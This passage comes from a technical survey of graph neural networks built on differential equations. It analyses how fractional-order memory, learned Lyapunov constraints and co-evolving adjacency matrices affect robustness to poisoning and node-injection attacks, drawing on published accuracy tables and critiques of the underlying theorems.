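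Large solver steps can amplify a pattern of features that the exact solution shrinks. Suppose the vector field shrinks a pattern at a rate of 2. At β = 0.5, the exact solution keeps 16% of it at t = 3, but three solver steps of length 1 multiply it by −5.1. Euler's method on the ordinary flow, with the same steps, multiplies it by −1. The theorems below concern the exact solution.

### The perturbation theorems

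The bounds use the Mittag-Leffler function,

E_β(z) = Σ_j z^j / Γ(jβ + 1), with j = 0, 1, 2, …

When β = 1, E_β(z) equals exp(z). In general, E_β(λt^β) solves the fractional equation D^β y = λy with y(0) = 1, just as exp(λt) solves the ordinary equation y′ = λy with the same initial condition.

Kang and colleagues state three theorems for 0 < β ≤ 1 and a vector field with Lipschitz constant L. They take the first two from a 2010 book by Kai Diethelm.

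- **Changed features.** Let ε be the distance between the clean and attacked starting states. If ε is sufficiently small, there is a time h > 0 such that both solutions exist up to h and stay within c₁ ε E_β(Lh^β) of each other.
- **Changed edges.** Let ε instead be the largest difference between the clean and altered vector fields on a closed and bounded set containing both solutions. If ε is sufficiently small, the same bound holds with another constant, c₂.
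- **The order β.** If L < 1 and T is sufficiently large, E_β(LT^β) increases with β on any interval from a fixed positive number up to 1.

The bound for a fractional flow is therefore tighter than the bound for the ordinary flow with the same F and T, provided that c₁ and c₂ don't depend on β. If a single L holds for all states, the integral form of the equation settles the constants and removes the need for a small ε. The bound for features becomes

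‖E(T)‖ ≤ E_β(LT^β) ‖E(0)‖,

and an edge attack that changes the field by at most η moves the features by at most (η/L)(E_β(LT^β) − 1). At β = 1 these are the earlier exponential bounds.

### When the bound is tighter

At β = 0.5 the Mittag-Leffler function equals exp(z²)(1 + erf(z)), where erf is the error function. For T = 3 and L = 0.5, the growth factor is 3.77, compared with 4.48 for the ordinary flow. For L = 1 it is 39.9, compared with 20.1, so memory nearly doubles the bound. The two bounds are equal at L ≈ 0.69.

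The reversal comes from the term E_β(LT^β) in the proof of the third theorem. For large T, this term is close to (1/β) exp(L^(1/β) T). At β = 0.5 the exponent is L²T, which is smaller than the exponent LT at β = 1 if L is below 1 and larger if L is above 1.

The condition on T also matters, because with L = 0.5 and T = 1 the factor is larger at β = 0.5 (1.95) than for the ordinary flow (1.65). The proof also requires LT^β to exceed 1, so with L = 0.5, T must be above 4 at β = 0.5 and above 1,024 at β = 0.1.

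Linear GRAND generally doesn't satisfy L < 1. The FROND paper uses a graph without self-loops, so the attention matrix A has zeros on its diagonal and its eigenvalues sum to zero. One eigenvalue is 1, so another must have a negative real part, which means A − I stretches some pattern of features by a factor of more than 1. If every node puts a fifth of its attention weight on itself, L falls by a fifth but can still be as high as 1.6. In GraphCON, the velocity Y is the rate of change of X, so a change in Y alone changes that rate by the same amount, and L is at least 1. GraphBel mixes more slowly and might satisfy the condition, but Kang and colleagues don't report L for any trained network.

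The condition also depends on the unit of time. Halving F and doubling T leaves the output of an ordinary flow unchanged, so L = 2 with T = 3, L = 1 with T = 6 and L = 0.5 with T = 12 all give a growth factor of 403. At β = 0.5, the growth factors for these three pairs are about 325,000, 807 and 39.9, respectively.

### What happens to the perturbation itself

Like the earlier bounds with L, these can't show that a perturbation shrinks, even though most perturbations do in GRAND with constant symmetric weights. For a linear flow, we can calculate the outcome exactly for each pattern of features. The table gives the size at T = 3 of a perturbation that starts at size 1.

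| Behaviour in the ordinary flow | Ordinary flow | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Grows at rate 1 | 20.1 | 39.9 |
| Grows at rate 0.5 | 4.48 | 3.77 |
| Oscillates at rate 1 | 1 | 0.41 |
| Decays at rate 0.4 | 0.301 | 0.529 |
| Decays at rate 1 | 0.050 | 0.287 |

Memory reduces slow growth and damps oscillations, so F-GraphCON loses energy even in the special case where GraphCON conserves it. But at T = 3, memory also preserves perturbations that diffusion would have removed. It preserves the differences between classes in the same way, so it can't selectively remove the perturbations.

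In the earlier example of two classes that start at 1 and 0, with a boundary at 0.5, memory makes an attack on all nodes harder but an attack on a single node easier. The distance between the classes decays at a rate of 0.4, so by T = 3 the classes have reached 0.65 and 0.35 in the ordinary flow, and 0.76 and 0.24 in the fractional flow with β = 0.5. An attacker who lowers every node equally must lower them by 0.15 to flip the first class in the ordinary flow, and by 0.26 in the fractional one. An attacker who lowers a single node must lower it by 3.0 in the ordinary flow, but only by 0.92 in the fractional one.

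If the attacker changes only edges or injects nodes, the target's own starting features are still correct, and memory preserves them. Suppose a paper starts at 1, its class has positive values, and false neighbours keep its neighbourhood average at −0.3. By T = 3, the paper reaches −0.24 in the ordinary flow and 0.07 in the fractional flow with β = 0.5, so only the fractional flow classifies it correctly. But the ordinary flow also gives 0.07 if it stops at T = 1.25, so in this example memory has the same effect as less mixing.

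Kang and colleagues attribute the robustness to past states, which reduce the effect of a perturbation. That explanation doesn't fit an attack on a node's own features, because the features are altered from the start, so every remembered state contains the alteration.

### Poisoned graphs

Kang and colleagues trained and tested the models on graphs that Metattack had altered. The table gives accuracy in percent.

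| Graph, edges changed | GRAND | F-GRAND | GraphBel | F-GraphBel | GraphCON | F-GraphCON |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, none | 82.2 | 81.3 | 80.3 | 79.1 | 83.1 | 80.9 |
| Cora, 5% | 79.0 | 78.8 | 77.7 | 76.1 | 77.9 | 77.8 |
| Cora, 25% | 55.3 | 64.5 | 62.3 | 67.6 | 53.2 | 65.3 |
| Citeseer, 25% | 60.2 | 65.5 | 61.2 | 64.6 | 57.3 | 66.7 |
| Pubmed, 25% | 83.7 | 86.5 | 85.1 | 86.1 | 80.8 | 86.2 |

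Every fractional model beats its ordinary counterpart when a quarter of the edges are changed, by up to 12 points, but none does when 5% are changed on Cora. These results fit poorly with the theorems, which are about sufficiently small perturbations and don't cover poisoning. On Pubmed, the fractional models were already more than two points better on the unaltered graph, which accounts for most of F-GRAND's lead and all of F-GraphBel's.

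The comparison with GAT needs a correction. For Cora with 10% to 25% of the edges changed, the robustness paper lists the same accuracies and standard deviations for GAT as for GCN, which looks like a copying error. At 25%, the FROND paper lists GAT's accuracy as 54.8% instead of 47.5%, which would put GAT about level with GRAND.

### Injected nodes

The gains are larger when the attacker adds nodes to the graph after the model is trained. On Cora, the attacker could again add 60 nodes with up to 20 edges each. On Computers, a graph of computer products on Amazon, the attacker could add 300 nodes with up to 150 edges each. All attacks in the next table are black-box except in the last row.

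| Graph, attack | GRAND | F-GRAND | GraphBel | F-GraphBel | GraphCON | F-GraphCON |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, none | 85.9 | 86.4 | 79.1 | 77.6 | 83.1 | 82.4 |
| Cora, PGD | 36.8 | 56.4 | 63.9 | 69.5 | 48.4 | 56.7 |
| Cora, TDGIA | 40.0 | 54.9 | 53.2 | 56.9 | 46.4 | 54.2 |
| Cora, MetaGIA | 37.9 | 53.4 | 66.7 | 72.0 | 52.2 | 64.0 |
| Citeseer, TDGIA | 30.0 | 50.7 | 47.9 | 65.5 | 30.9 | 54.7 |
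| Pubmed, PGD | 44.6 | 59.6 | 67.8 | 82.1 | 45.9 | 51.2 |
| Computers, TDGIA | 65.5 | 84.7 | 87.7 | 87.8 | 68.7 | 90.5 |
| Computers, TDGIA, white-box | 15.1 | 72.0 | 53.8 | 86.2 | 4.3 | 66.4 |

F-GRAND is 15 to 20 points more accurate than GRAND under attack on Cora, without losing clean accuracy. F-GraphBel improves less on GraphBel there, and not at all under the black-box attacks on Computers, where GraphBel had hardly lost any accuracy. The white-box gains are the largest, but Kang and colleagues report them for only one graph. Some of the averages are also uncertain, such as F-GRAND's 59.6% on Pubmed, which has a standard deviation of 11.7 points.

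None of the fractional flows matches HANG. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, HANG kept more than 78% accuracy on Cora under both PGD and TDGIA with the same budget. The two studies may have prepared the graph differently, but their scores for GRAND are within three points of each other.

All of these attacks change edges or add nodes rather than altering the features of existing nodes, so they test memory where the example above suggests it should help. But slower mixing alone might explain much of the gain, since heat flow became much more robust when Song and colleagues slowed it with one learned constant. Comparing F-GRAND with an ordinary GRAND that stops earlier would separate the two effects.

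### Choosing the order

Kang and colleagues also varied β and found that, in all three models, accuracy under each of the three injection attacks falls as β rises. They consider this consistent with their third theorem, but slower mixing would produce the same trend.

Without an attack, the best β depends on the graph. In the FROND paper's tests at T = 8, F-GRAND's accuracy on Cora rose from 74.8% at β = 0.1 to 79.6% at 0.5 and 82.7% at 0.9, and was 82.4% at β = 1. The strongest memory (β = 0.1) therefore lowered clean accuracy on Cora by about eight points. On Airport, a tree-like graph, accuracy was instead higher with strong memory, falling from 97.1% at β = 0.1 to 78.9% at β = 1.

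*Neural Variable-Order Fractional Differential Equation Networks* (2025) covers equations whose fractional order varies. The theorem about β compares one constant order with another, so it gives no guarantee for these networks. Other researchers have kept the order constant and added a Lyapunov constraint to the fractional flow.

Memory also combines well with other defences. Under PGD on Pubmed, the edge-filtering defence GNNGuard raised GraphCON's accuracy from 45.9% to 63.6% and F-GraphCON's from 51.2% to 83.4%. On Citeseer, adversarial training raised F-GRAND's accuracy from between 51% and 61% to at least 71% under all three injection attacks. Kang and colleagues give no figures for an ordinary flow trained in the same way, so it is unknown how much of that improvement is due to memory.

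## Can a learned Lyapunov function guarantee robustness?

HANG conserves its energy, like a pendulum without friction. A pendulum with friction loses energy and comes to rest at the same point however someone nudges it on the way. In 2026 Chu and colleagues built this behaviour into graph neural flows, using a learned energy function that must decrease over time. Under most attacks their models are far more accurate than the original flows. But their stability theorem treats the features of every class alike, so it can't guarantee that any prediction stays the same.

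### Lyapunov's direct method

Lyapunov's direct method proves that an equilibrium is stable without solving the differential equation. It requires a function V that is zero at the equilibrium, positive at every other state, and falls along every trajectory. V changes at the rate

dV/dt = ⟨∇V, F⟩,

where ∇V is the gradient of V and F is the vector field, so one can check the sign without knowing any trajectory. For an equilibrium at zero, two further conditions also give the speed of convergence:

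‖X‖² ≤ V(X) ≤ K‖X‖²  and  dV/dt ≤ −cV, with c > 0.

V then falls at least as fast as exp(−ct).

Lyapunov's indirect method instead approximates the field near an equilibrium with a linear one and checks the linear field's eigenvalues. It can establish stability only for states close to the equilibrium, while the direct method can establish it for all states.

### Projecting the vector field

It is usually hard to find a suitable V for a given system. Manek and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Stable Deep Dynamics Models*, avoid the search by learning V and the field together and correcting the field wherever V would fall too slowly:

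F̂ = F − ∇V · max(0, φ) / ‖∇V‖², where φ = ⟨∇V, F⟩ + cV.

If φ is zero or negative, V already falls fast enough and F stays as it is. Otherwise the formula makes the smallest change to F that gives dV/dt = −cV. This works even for a network with random weights, whereas a penalty during training only encourages stability at the training points.

For example, let V = ‖x‖² and c = 1, and suppose the field at the point (1, 0) is (1, 2). Then ∇V is (2, 0) and φ is 3, so the projection subtracts (1.5, 0) and leaves (−0.5, 2). The state now moves towards the origin instead of away from it, but its sideways speed is still 2, because the projection controls only the distance from the origin and not the direction of the features.

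The correction applies to the exact flow, but an Euler step of length 1 from the same point leads to (0.5, 2) and raises V from 1 to 4.25. *Almost Surely Stable Deep Dynamics* (2021) develops a separate construction for discrete-time models.

V also can't have a second minimum, because ∇V would be zero there and the formula would divide by zero. Manek and Kolter therefore use an input-convex neural network g. Its output is a convex function of its input, because the weights between its layers are positive and its activation functions are convex and never decrease. They set

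V(x) = σ(g(x) − g(0)) + ε‖x‖²,

where σ is a smoothed version of the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. V is then convex, and its only minimum is at x = 0.

One of the test systems was a damped pendulum, which comes to rest at a single point, whereas a classifier has to send inputs of different classes to different places.

### From image classifiers to graphs

The image classifier SODEF, introduced in *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks* (Kang, Ding and colleagues, 2021), instead uses the indirect method to make equilibria stable. Its training objective makes each diagonal entry of the Jacobian negative and larger in magnitude than the sum of the magnitudes of the other entries in its row. All eigenvalues of such a matrix have negative real parts.

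Stable equilibria of different classes may still lie close together, which leaves each with only a small safe neighbourhood. SODEF therefore has a fixed last layer with one vector per class, and these vectors point as far apart as possible. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, adding this layer to an ordinary neural differential equation raised its accuracy from 12.9% to 47.6% under a one-step gradient attack, but only from 7.8% to 14.7% under PGD.

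In *Lyapunov-Stable Deep Equilibrium Models*, Chu, Wei and colleagues (2024) used the convex Lyapunov function in image classifiers that solve for the fixed point of a single layer. The 2026 graph models use the same function with ε = 1. Chu and colleagues apply the projection to GRAND, GraphBel and GraphCON, and call the results IL-GRAND, IL-GraphBel and IL-GraphCON, where IL stands for "integer-order Lyapunov". Their FL models start from the fractional versions of these flows, in which the Caputo derivative adds memory of past states.

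Training has two stages. The first trains the ordinary flow until its training accuracy stops fluctuating, which is taken as a sign that the flow has reached an equilibrium. But steady accuracy only shows that the weights have stopped improving, and the features may still be moving at time T. The second stage mainly trains the network for V and a last layer intended to separate the classes' equilibria.

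### What the proof guarantees

The proof combines the two conditions above. Since V is at least the squared length of the features and decays at rate c,

‖X(T)‖² ≤ V(X(T)) ≤ exp(−cT) V(X(0)) ≤ K exp(−cT) ‖X(0)‖².

Taking the square root gives

‖X(T)‖ ≤ √K exp(−cT/2) ‖X(0)‖.

With c = 1 and T = 10, the exponential factor is exp(−5), or about 0.007. Chu and colleagues don't report the value of c in their experiments.

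The bound also holds after an attack on the edges, because the projection corrects the altered field in the same way. This is more than the theorems for the other flows offer. But the bound limits the gap between a clean and an attacked output no more tightly than the gap between any two outputs, including those of two clean graphs with different labels, so it is never informative by the standard of Gany and colleagues.

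The projected flow has only one equilibrium, the state in which every feature of every node is zero, although Chu and colleagues write about equilibria of different classes. At every other state, V is positive and therefore falling, so the features must be changing. Chu and colleagues also compare their model to an associative memory, which stores each memory as a separate minimum of an energy function and corrects small errors by returning to that minimum. A convex V can't have separate minima, so it can store only one memory.

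A flow can meet the Lyapunov condition without becoming more robust, just as raising α above 1 stabilised GRAND without protecting its predictions. For example, the flow dx/dt = −x/2 satisfies the condition with V = x² and c = 1, but it shrinks the distance between classes and the size of any perturbation by the same factor.

A flow can even become less robust while meeting the condition. The earlier two-dimensional flow with decay rates 1 and 5 satisfies the condition with V = ‖x‖² and c = 2, but a 1% perturbation eventually changed the prediction.

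A Lyapunov function V could support a certificate if each class had its own minimum. The states around that minimum with V below some level would form a region that no trajectory leaves. If the readout gave the whole region one label, every input that started there would keep that label. *Resilient Graph Neural Networks* (2023) uses such regions in a framework for controlled neural differential equations. Chu and colleagues list "certified robustness" among their paper's keywords but don't calculate a safe perturbation size for any node.

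### The layer that should separate the classes

Chu and colleagues rely on the last layer to separate the classes, which the theorem doesn't cover. They require the layer's output Y to satisfy YᵀY = I, which makes its columns perpendicular and of length 1. But the columns are features and the rows are nodes, so this condition doesn't force nodes of different classes apart. Scaling the columns back up to length 1 also magnifies whatever remains of the attacker's perturbation. A layer with orthonormal weights would instead preserve distances, so it couldn't widen a gap that the flow had closed.

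The experiments suggest that the separating layer contributes little to the integer-order models. When Chu and colleagues replaced it with an ordinary layer, IL-GRAND's accuracy on Cora under the PGD injection attack fell only from 79.0% to 78.9%. The separating layer helped in 16 of the 27 tests of the IL models under attack, and the average gain over all 27 was 0.3 points. IL-GraphCON did much worse with it under TDGIA on Cora, scoring 60.5% with the layer and 69.6% without it. The FL models benefited more consistently, with gains in 25 of 27 tests and an average gain of 1.9 points.

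GRAND scores 36.8% under PGD on Cora, so almost all of the improvement must come from other parts of the model. The projection may be responsible, but Chu and colleagues never switch it off while keeping the second training stage. The extra layers and training may matter too. On the clean Cora graph, IL-GraphBel scores 85.7% and GraphBel 79.1%, and pulling all features towards zero has no obvious reason to raise that score.

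### Projection with memory

For the FL models, the published projection formula replaces the gradient ∇V with the fractional derivative D^βV. This doesn't work as a projection because D^βV is a single number, so the formula subtracts the same amount from every entry of F. That doesn't ensure that V falls at the required rate.

The original projection would be enough. For any convex V,

D^βV ≤ ⟨∇V, D^βX⟩,

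so a field that satisfies ⟨∇V, F̂⟩ ≤ −cV also gives D^βV ≤ −cV. V is then at most E_β(−cT^β) times its starting value, where E_β is the Mittag-Leffler function. With β = 0.5, c = 1 and T = 10, this factor is 0.17 for V and 0.41 for the length of the features. The fractional guarantee is much weaker than the ordinary one, but it also allows more of the difference between classes to survive.

Chu and colleagues found that the FL models' accuracy under attack rises with β, and attributed this to faster convergence. But in the 2024 tests of fractional flows without a Lyapunov constraint, accuracy fell as β rose. Faster convergence also can't be the whole explanation because the IL models, which have β = 1, should then be the most robust, but each FL model beat the corresponding IL model in all nine black-box tests on Cora.

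### Accuracy under injected nodes

The next table gives accuracy in percent under black-box attacks, with the same attack budgets on Cora and Computers as in the fractional-flow tests.

| Graph, attack | GRAND | IL-GRAND | FL-GRAND | FL-GraphBel | FL-GraphCON | HANG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, PGD | 36.8 | 79.0 | 80.8 | 82.6 | 74.3 | 78.4 |
| Cora, TDGIA | 40.0 | 73.4 | 78.1 | 81.9 | 77.1 | 79.8 |
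| Cora, MetaGIA | 37.9 | 74.6 | 78.7 | 82.8 | 67.7 | 77.5 |
| Citeseer, PGD | 42.2 | 71.6 | 72.0 | 73.2 | 61.5 | 72.3 |
| Computers, TDGIA | 65.5 | 91.1 | 90.4 | 87.9 | 90.6 | not given |
| Pubmed, PGD | 44.6 | 63.0 | 61.7 | 74.2 | 61.8 | 81.8 |
| Pubmed, TDGIA | 46.3 | 60.1 | 60.6 | 72.9 | 70.2 | 86.6 |
| Pubmed, MetaGIA | 44.1 | 66.9 | 68.7 | 80.2 | 56.1 | 87.6 |

IL-GRAND is about twice as accurate as GRAND on Cora. Zhao and colleagues found in 2023 that Lyapunov stability helps most when added to a Hamiltonian flow. But IL-GRAND has no Hamiltonian and matches HANG under PGD on Cora, so a model doesn't need an energy-conserving flow to score high in this test.

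Chu and colleagues' conclusion that their models outperform HANG in most settings holds for FL-GraphBel but not for most of the others. FL-GraphBel leads HANG in all six black-box tests on Cora and Citeseer, though by less than one point on Citeseer. On Pubmed, HANG leads all six of their models by at least seven points.

The constraint can also lower accuracy without an attack. On the clean Citeseer graph, IL-GraphCON scored 63.1% and GraphCON 72.1%.

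Larger attacks do more damage. With 200 injected nodes of up to 160 edges each on Cora, FL-GRAND's accuracy under PGD fell to 52.0%. FL-GraphBel scored 66.4%, about the same as the 66.0% Zhao and colleagues reported for HANG. Under MetaGIA with the same budget, FL-GraphBel scored 58.6% and HANG 68.4%.

### Poisoned graphs

The results under poisoning included large gains and large losses. The table gives percent accuracy after Metattack changed a quarter of the edges, and on the unaltered Pubmed graph for comparison.

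| Graph, edges changed | GRAND | IL-GRAND | FL-GRAND | GraphCON | IL-GraphCON | FL-GraphCON |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, 25% | 55.3 | 76.0 | 76.7 | 53.2 | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Citeseer, 25% | 60.2 | 65.3 | 67.2 | 57.3 | 69.8 | 69.2 |
| Pubmed, none | 85.1 | 81.6 | 85.7 | 84.7 | 83.5 | 87.2 |
| Pubmed, 25% | 83.7 | 68.2 | 84.2 | 80.8 | 68.1 | 85.8 |

On Pubmed, the attack lowers GRAND's accuracy by 1.4 points and IL-GRAND's by 13.5, so the constrained model is much easier to poison than the original. IL-GraphCON has the same weakness, and IL-GraphBel has a milder one. Chu and colleagues don't discuss these losses. The FL models avoid them, perhaps because memory makes the features shrink more slowly. It is less clear whether the constraint improves on memory alone, since the unconstrained F-GRAND scored 80.0% in this comparison but 86.5% in the 2024 tests.

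Under light poisoning, with 5% of the edges changed, the results depend on the graph. All three IL models score less than two points below the original flows on Cora, less than two points above them on Citeseer, and 1.8 to 4.9 points below them on Pubmed. With 25% of the edges changed, the IL models beat the original flows on Cora and Citeseer by a much larger margin, about 4 to 21 points, even though Chu and colleagues present their theory as protection against minor perturbations.

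### White-box attacks and adversarial training

The white-box tests cover only Cora and Citeseer, so they leave out Pubmed, where the black-box results were weakest. AT stands for adversarial training.

| Graph, attack | GRAND | IL-GRAND | FL-GRAND | FL-GRAND with AT | GraphBel | FL-GraphBel | FL-GraphBel with AT | HANG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, PGD | 36.0 | 70.0 | 72.2 | 72.8 | 37.2 | 59.4 | 61.4 | 67.7 |
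| Cora, TDGIA | 14.7 | 58.6 | 56.7 | 59.3 | 15.5 | 67.5 | 69.1 | 64.5 |
| Citeseer, PGD | 38.6 | 66.6 | 66.8 | 68.0 | 32.2 | 66.2 | 70.5 | 67.5 |
| Citeseer, TDGIA | 30.1 | 54.9 | 54.3 | 55.4 | 16.3 | 75.6 | 76.1 | 63.3 |

The constrained models again do far better than the original flows, but none of them beats HANG in every comparison. Without adversarial training, HANG wins 16 of its 24 comparisons with the six constrained models. FL-GraphBel scores higher on Citeseer under TDGIA (75.6%) than without an attack (74.7%), which may be another case of gradient masking.

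Adversarial training improved the FL models in every white-box test, by 0.5 to 7.0 points and 2.0 on average. The largest gain was FL-GraphCON's on Citeseer under PGD, from 58.2% to 65.2%. These gains are small compared with the 20 points that HANG gained from adversarial training on Pubmed under the same attack, although the two studies used different graphs.

In Chu and colleagues' measurements on Cora, with ten steps of length 1, the constraint roughly doubled the training time of the integer-order flows, from 1.2–1.4 seconds per epoch to 2.3–2.7 seconds. Prediction took about four times as long, rising from 0.02–0.03 seconds to 0.08–0.12 seconds. Chu and colleagues describe the extra running time as slight.

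## Is it enough to let the features evolve while the graph stays fixed?

In the flows so far, the attacker's changes to the edges remain throughout. A false citation therefore affects the features for as long as the flow runs, and even if the flow is contractive, the bound on this effect grows with the integration time. Moshe Eliasof, Davide Murari, Ferdia Sherry and Carola-Bibiane Schönlieb raise this objection in *Resilient Graph Neural Networks*. The adjacency matrix controls how features spread, so they expect a defence that leaves the attacked matrix unchanged to perform worse. Their network, CSGNN (Coupled dynamical Systems GNN), updates the matrix along with the features. This improves accuracy under attack, but most of the network's advantage over a GCN remains when the matrix is held fixed.

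### A flow for the features and a flow for the edges

CSGNN takes Euler steps through the system

dX/dt = F(X, A),  dA/dt = R(A),

and each step is one layer. The coupling runs in one direction only, because the features depend on the adjacency matrix but the matrix changes without regard to the features.

The feature update is

X(l+1) = X(l) − h Gᵀσ(G X(l) W) Wᵀ S.

G computes a weighted difference a_ij(x_i − x_j) for every edge, and Gᵀ collects these differences at the nodes. W and S are learned matrices, and S is symmetric. The function σ is LeakyReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a small slope b.

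On an undirected graph the nonlinearity cancels. Each edge contributes once in each direction, with opposite signs, and σ(z) − σ(−z) = (1 + b)z for every z. The update becomes

x_i(l+1) = x_i(l) − h(1 + b) Σ_j a_ij² (x_i(l) − x_j(l)) W Wᵀ S.

This is heat diffusion with squared edge weights, combined with mixing of features within each node. The encoder and readout are also linear, so for any given graph, the class scores of a trained CSGNN are a linear function of the node features.

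Eliasof and colleagues prove that this update is contractive in the usual length ‖X‖ if S is a positive multiple λ of the identity matrix and h is small enough. The simplified formula gives the limit explicitly:

h ≤ 2 / ((1 + b) λ ‖W‖² ℓ),

where ℓ is the largest eigenvalue of the graph Laplacian with squared weights. On Cora ℓ is at least 169 in the first layer, because one paper has 168 neighbours. With λ = ‖W‖ = 1, h must therefore stay below 0.012, while the search for good settings covered step sizes from 0.01 to 1. For other matrices S with only positive eigenvalues, the paper proves a weaker property, that a convex energy based on the differences across edges doesn't increase when h is small.

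### The adjacency update

The edges follow

A(l+1) = A(l) + h σ(M(A(l))),

where M is a linear map. Renumbering the nodes must only renumber the result, and a symmetric matrix must stay symmetric. These two requirements lead to a map with nine learnable numbers, k₁ to k₉. For two different nodes i and j,

M(A)_ij = k₁a_ij + k₃(d_i + d_j)/2n + k₅s/n² + k₇p/n² + k₉(a_ii + a_jj)/2n.

Here d_i is the sum of row i, s is the sum of all entries, p is the sum of the diagonal and n is the number of nodes. Diagonal entries have the additional terms k₂a_ii + k₄d_i + k₆s/n + k₈p/n. If k₃ or k₅ is not zero, two papers with no citation between them can also get a weight.

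The distance between two matrices is the sum of the absolute differences between their entries, written ‖A′ − A‖₁. For matrices of zeros and ones it equals the number of changed entries, the usual measure of an attacker's budget, so one added edge counts as 2. With κ = |k₂| + … + |k₉|, the contraction theorem has three conditions:

- α is zero or negative.
- k₁ equals α − κ.
- h is at most 2/(2κ − α).

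The number α, which the designer chooses, controls how strongly the update contracts.

In the earlier example, an attacker adds a false edge between papers 2 and 3 to a graph of two pairs of papers. All three conditions hold if k₂ to k₉ are zero, α = −2, h = 1 and b = 0.1. With these values, one layer changes every entry of 1 to 1 + σ(−2) = 0.8 and leaves every entry of 0 unchanged. The distance between the clean and attacked matrices falls from 2 to 1.6 after one layer and to 1.02 after three.

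But the genuine edges have shrunk by the same factor, so the false edge still has as much weight as each of them. The shrinkage only slows the spread of features, to 64% of the previous rate after the first layer, because diffusion depends on the squared weights. Stopping an ordinary heat flow earlier has the same effect.

Other values of k₂ to k₉ can change the relative weights of edges, but only through row sums, self-loops and totals. The update doesn't take into account the papers' words or whether two papers share neighbours. A false edge and a genuine one receive the same update if they have the same weight and their end nodes have the same row sums and self-loops.

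### Where the contraction proof fails

The theorem as printed is wrong for LeakyReLU, because one step of its proof leaves out the slope of σ. A counterexample needs only two nodes, with k₅ = 1, the rest of k₂ to k₉ equal to zero, α = 0, h = 1 and b = 0.1. These values again meet the conditions. If the nodes share no edge, the adjacency matrix stays at zero. If they share an edge, the two entries for that edge fall from 1 to 0.95 and the two diagonal entries rise from 0 to 0.5. The distance between the two graphs therefore grows from 2 to 2.9.

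The distance grows because LeakyReLU weakens the negative update that should shrink the edge but not the positive update on the diagonal. The theorem becomes true under the stronger condition that |α| is at least (1/b − 1)κ, which is 9κ for a slope b of 0.1. In the hand-worked example κ is zero, so contraction holds there.

### What keeps different graphs apart

A contractive update also brings clean graphs closer together, including graphs whose nodes should get different labels. In the extreme case, the network would ignore the edges. Eliasof and colleagues say their model differs from such a network in its learned sensitivity to the graph.

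The theorem sets only an upper limit on the distance after each layer. If the step is less than half the permitted maximum, the new distance is also at least 1 − h(2κ − α) times the old one, so two different graphs can't become identical in a finite number of layers.

This doesn't ensure that the features stay far enough apart to classify correctly. That depends on training, which penalises wrong labels, and on the step size, the number of layers and α, which are chosen by accuracy on validation nodes. With a quarter of Cora's edges altered, accuracy was almost the same with four layers (74.5%) as with 16 (74.3%).

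### What holds for the two parts together

Eliasof and colleagues argue that in the combined continuous-time system, a weighted sum of the feature distance and the edge distance shrinks as long as the graph stays connected. Their proof assumes that the feature part and the edge part are each strictly contractive on their own. The feature part is not, because an equal shift of all nodes' features never decays, as in GRAND.

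A weaker result needs strict contraction only for the edges. Suppose the distance between the matrices decays at rate ν, the feature flow never increases distances on a given graph, and a unit change in the matrix alters the features' speed by at most B. Then

‖E(T)‖ ≤ ‖E(0)‖ + B ‖A′ − A‖₁ (1 − exp(−νT))/ν,

where E is the gap between attacked and clean features. For a fixed graph the last factor would be T. With α and b as in the hand-worked example, ν is 0.2, and at T = 3 the factor falls from 3 to 2.26. Letting the graph evolve thus lowers this part of the bound by a quarter.

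For the layered network, the paper gives a bound that uses only the fact that the distance between the matrices doesn't grow. Under this bound, the effect of changed edges can grow with the sum of the step sizes, as on a fixed graph. The paper states that each layer is contractive on its own, but that the composition of the layers generally is not.

### Accuracy on poisoned graphs

Eliasof and colleagues trained on 10% of the nodes, validated on another 10% and tested on the remaining 80%, and they averaged the results over ten runs. They used ready-made graphs altered by Metattack. Metattack is a poisoning attack, and the contraction theorems don't cover attacks of that kind.

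The main version of CSGNN fixes W as the identity and learns S freely, so its feature part need not be contractive. A second version, ECSGNN, enforces contraction. Mid-GCN is a GCN that keeps the middle frequencies of the features, the patterns that vary moderately between neighbours. Pro-GNN-fs is a version of the graph-cleaning defence Pro-GNN that also favours edges between nodes with similar features. The table gives accuracy in percent for each share of edges changed.

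| Graph, model | 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, GCN | 83.5 | 76.6 | 70.4 | 65.1 | 59.6 | 47.5 |
| Cora, Mid-GCN | 84.6 | 82.9 | 80.1 | 77.8 | 76.6 | 72.9 |
| Cora, CSGNN | 84.1 | 82.2 | 80.4 | 79.3 | 77.5 | 74.5 |
| Cora, ECSGNN | 82.8 | 80.6 | 79.2 | 76.3 | 73.9 | 72.3 |
| Citeseer, Mid-GCN | 74.2 | 74.3 | 73.6 | 73.7 | 71.5 | 69.1 |
| Citeseer, CSGNN | 74.9 | 74.9 | 74.0 | 73.8 | 73.0 | 72.9 |
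| Citeseer, ECSGNN | 75.0 | 75.0 | 74.0 | 73.7 | 72.9 | 72.9 |
| Pubmed, Pro-GNN | 87.3 | 87.2 | 87.2 | 87.2 | 87.2 | 86.8 |
| Pubmed, CSGNN | 87.4 | 87.2 | 87.1 | 87.1 | 86.6 | 86.6 |
| Polblogs, Pro-GNN-fs | 93.2 | 93.3 | 89.4 | 86.0 | 79.6 | 63.2 |
| Polblogs, CSGNN | 95.9 | 95.8 | 93.2 | 92.1 | 90.1 | 87.4 |

CSGNN leads the other defences in this table by a wide margin only on Polblogs. Even that lead isn't specific to an evolving graph, because HANG-quad, in its own tests, came within half a point of CSGNN on Polblogs with 25% of the edges changed. On Cora, GARNET beat CSGNN by 81.3% to 77.5% at a 20% perturbation rate.

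Enforcing contraction of the features lowers performance by between 1.2 and 3.6 points on Cora and makes almost no difference on Citeseer. The version without the constraint is at least as good in most cases, although Eliasof and colleagues conclude that contraction improves robustness, on the grounds that ECSGNN beats several other models.

They also examined 350 training runs of CSGNN on a Cora graph altered by Nettack. About 9% of the runs stretched distances by more than a factor of 1.2, and none of those exceeded 40% accuracy. Strong expansion therefore coincided with low accuracy, but an overly large step could cause both.

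### With and without the adjacency update

The most direct way to test the objection is to remove the adjacency update and keep the feature update. The next table shows accuracy in percent under the strongest version of each attack: Metattack with 25% of the edges changed, Nettack with five changes per target, and random noise that adds as many false edges as there are real ones.

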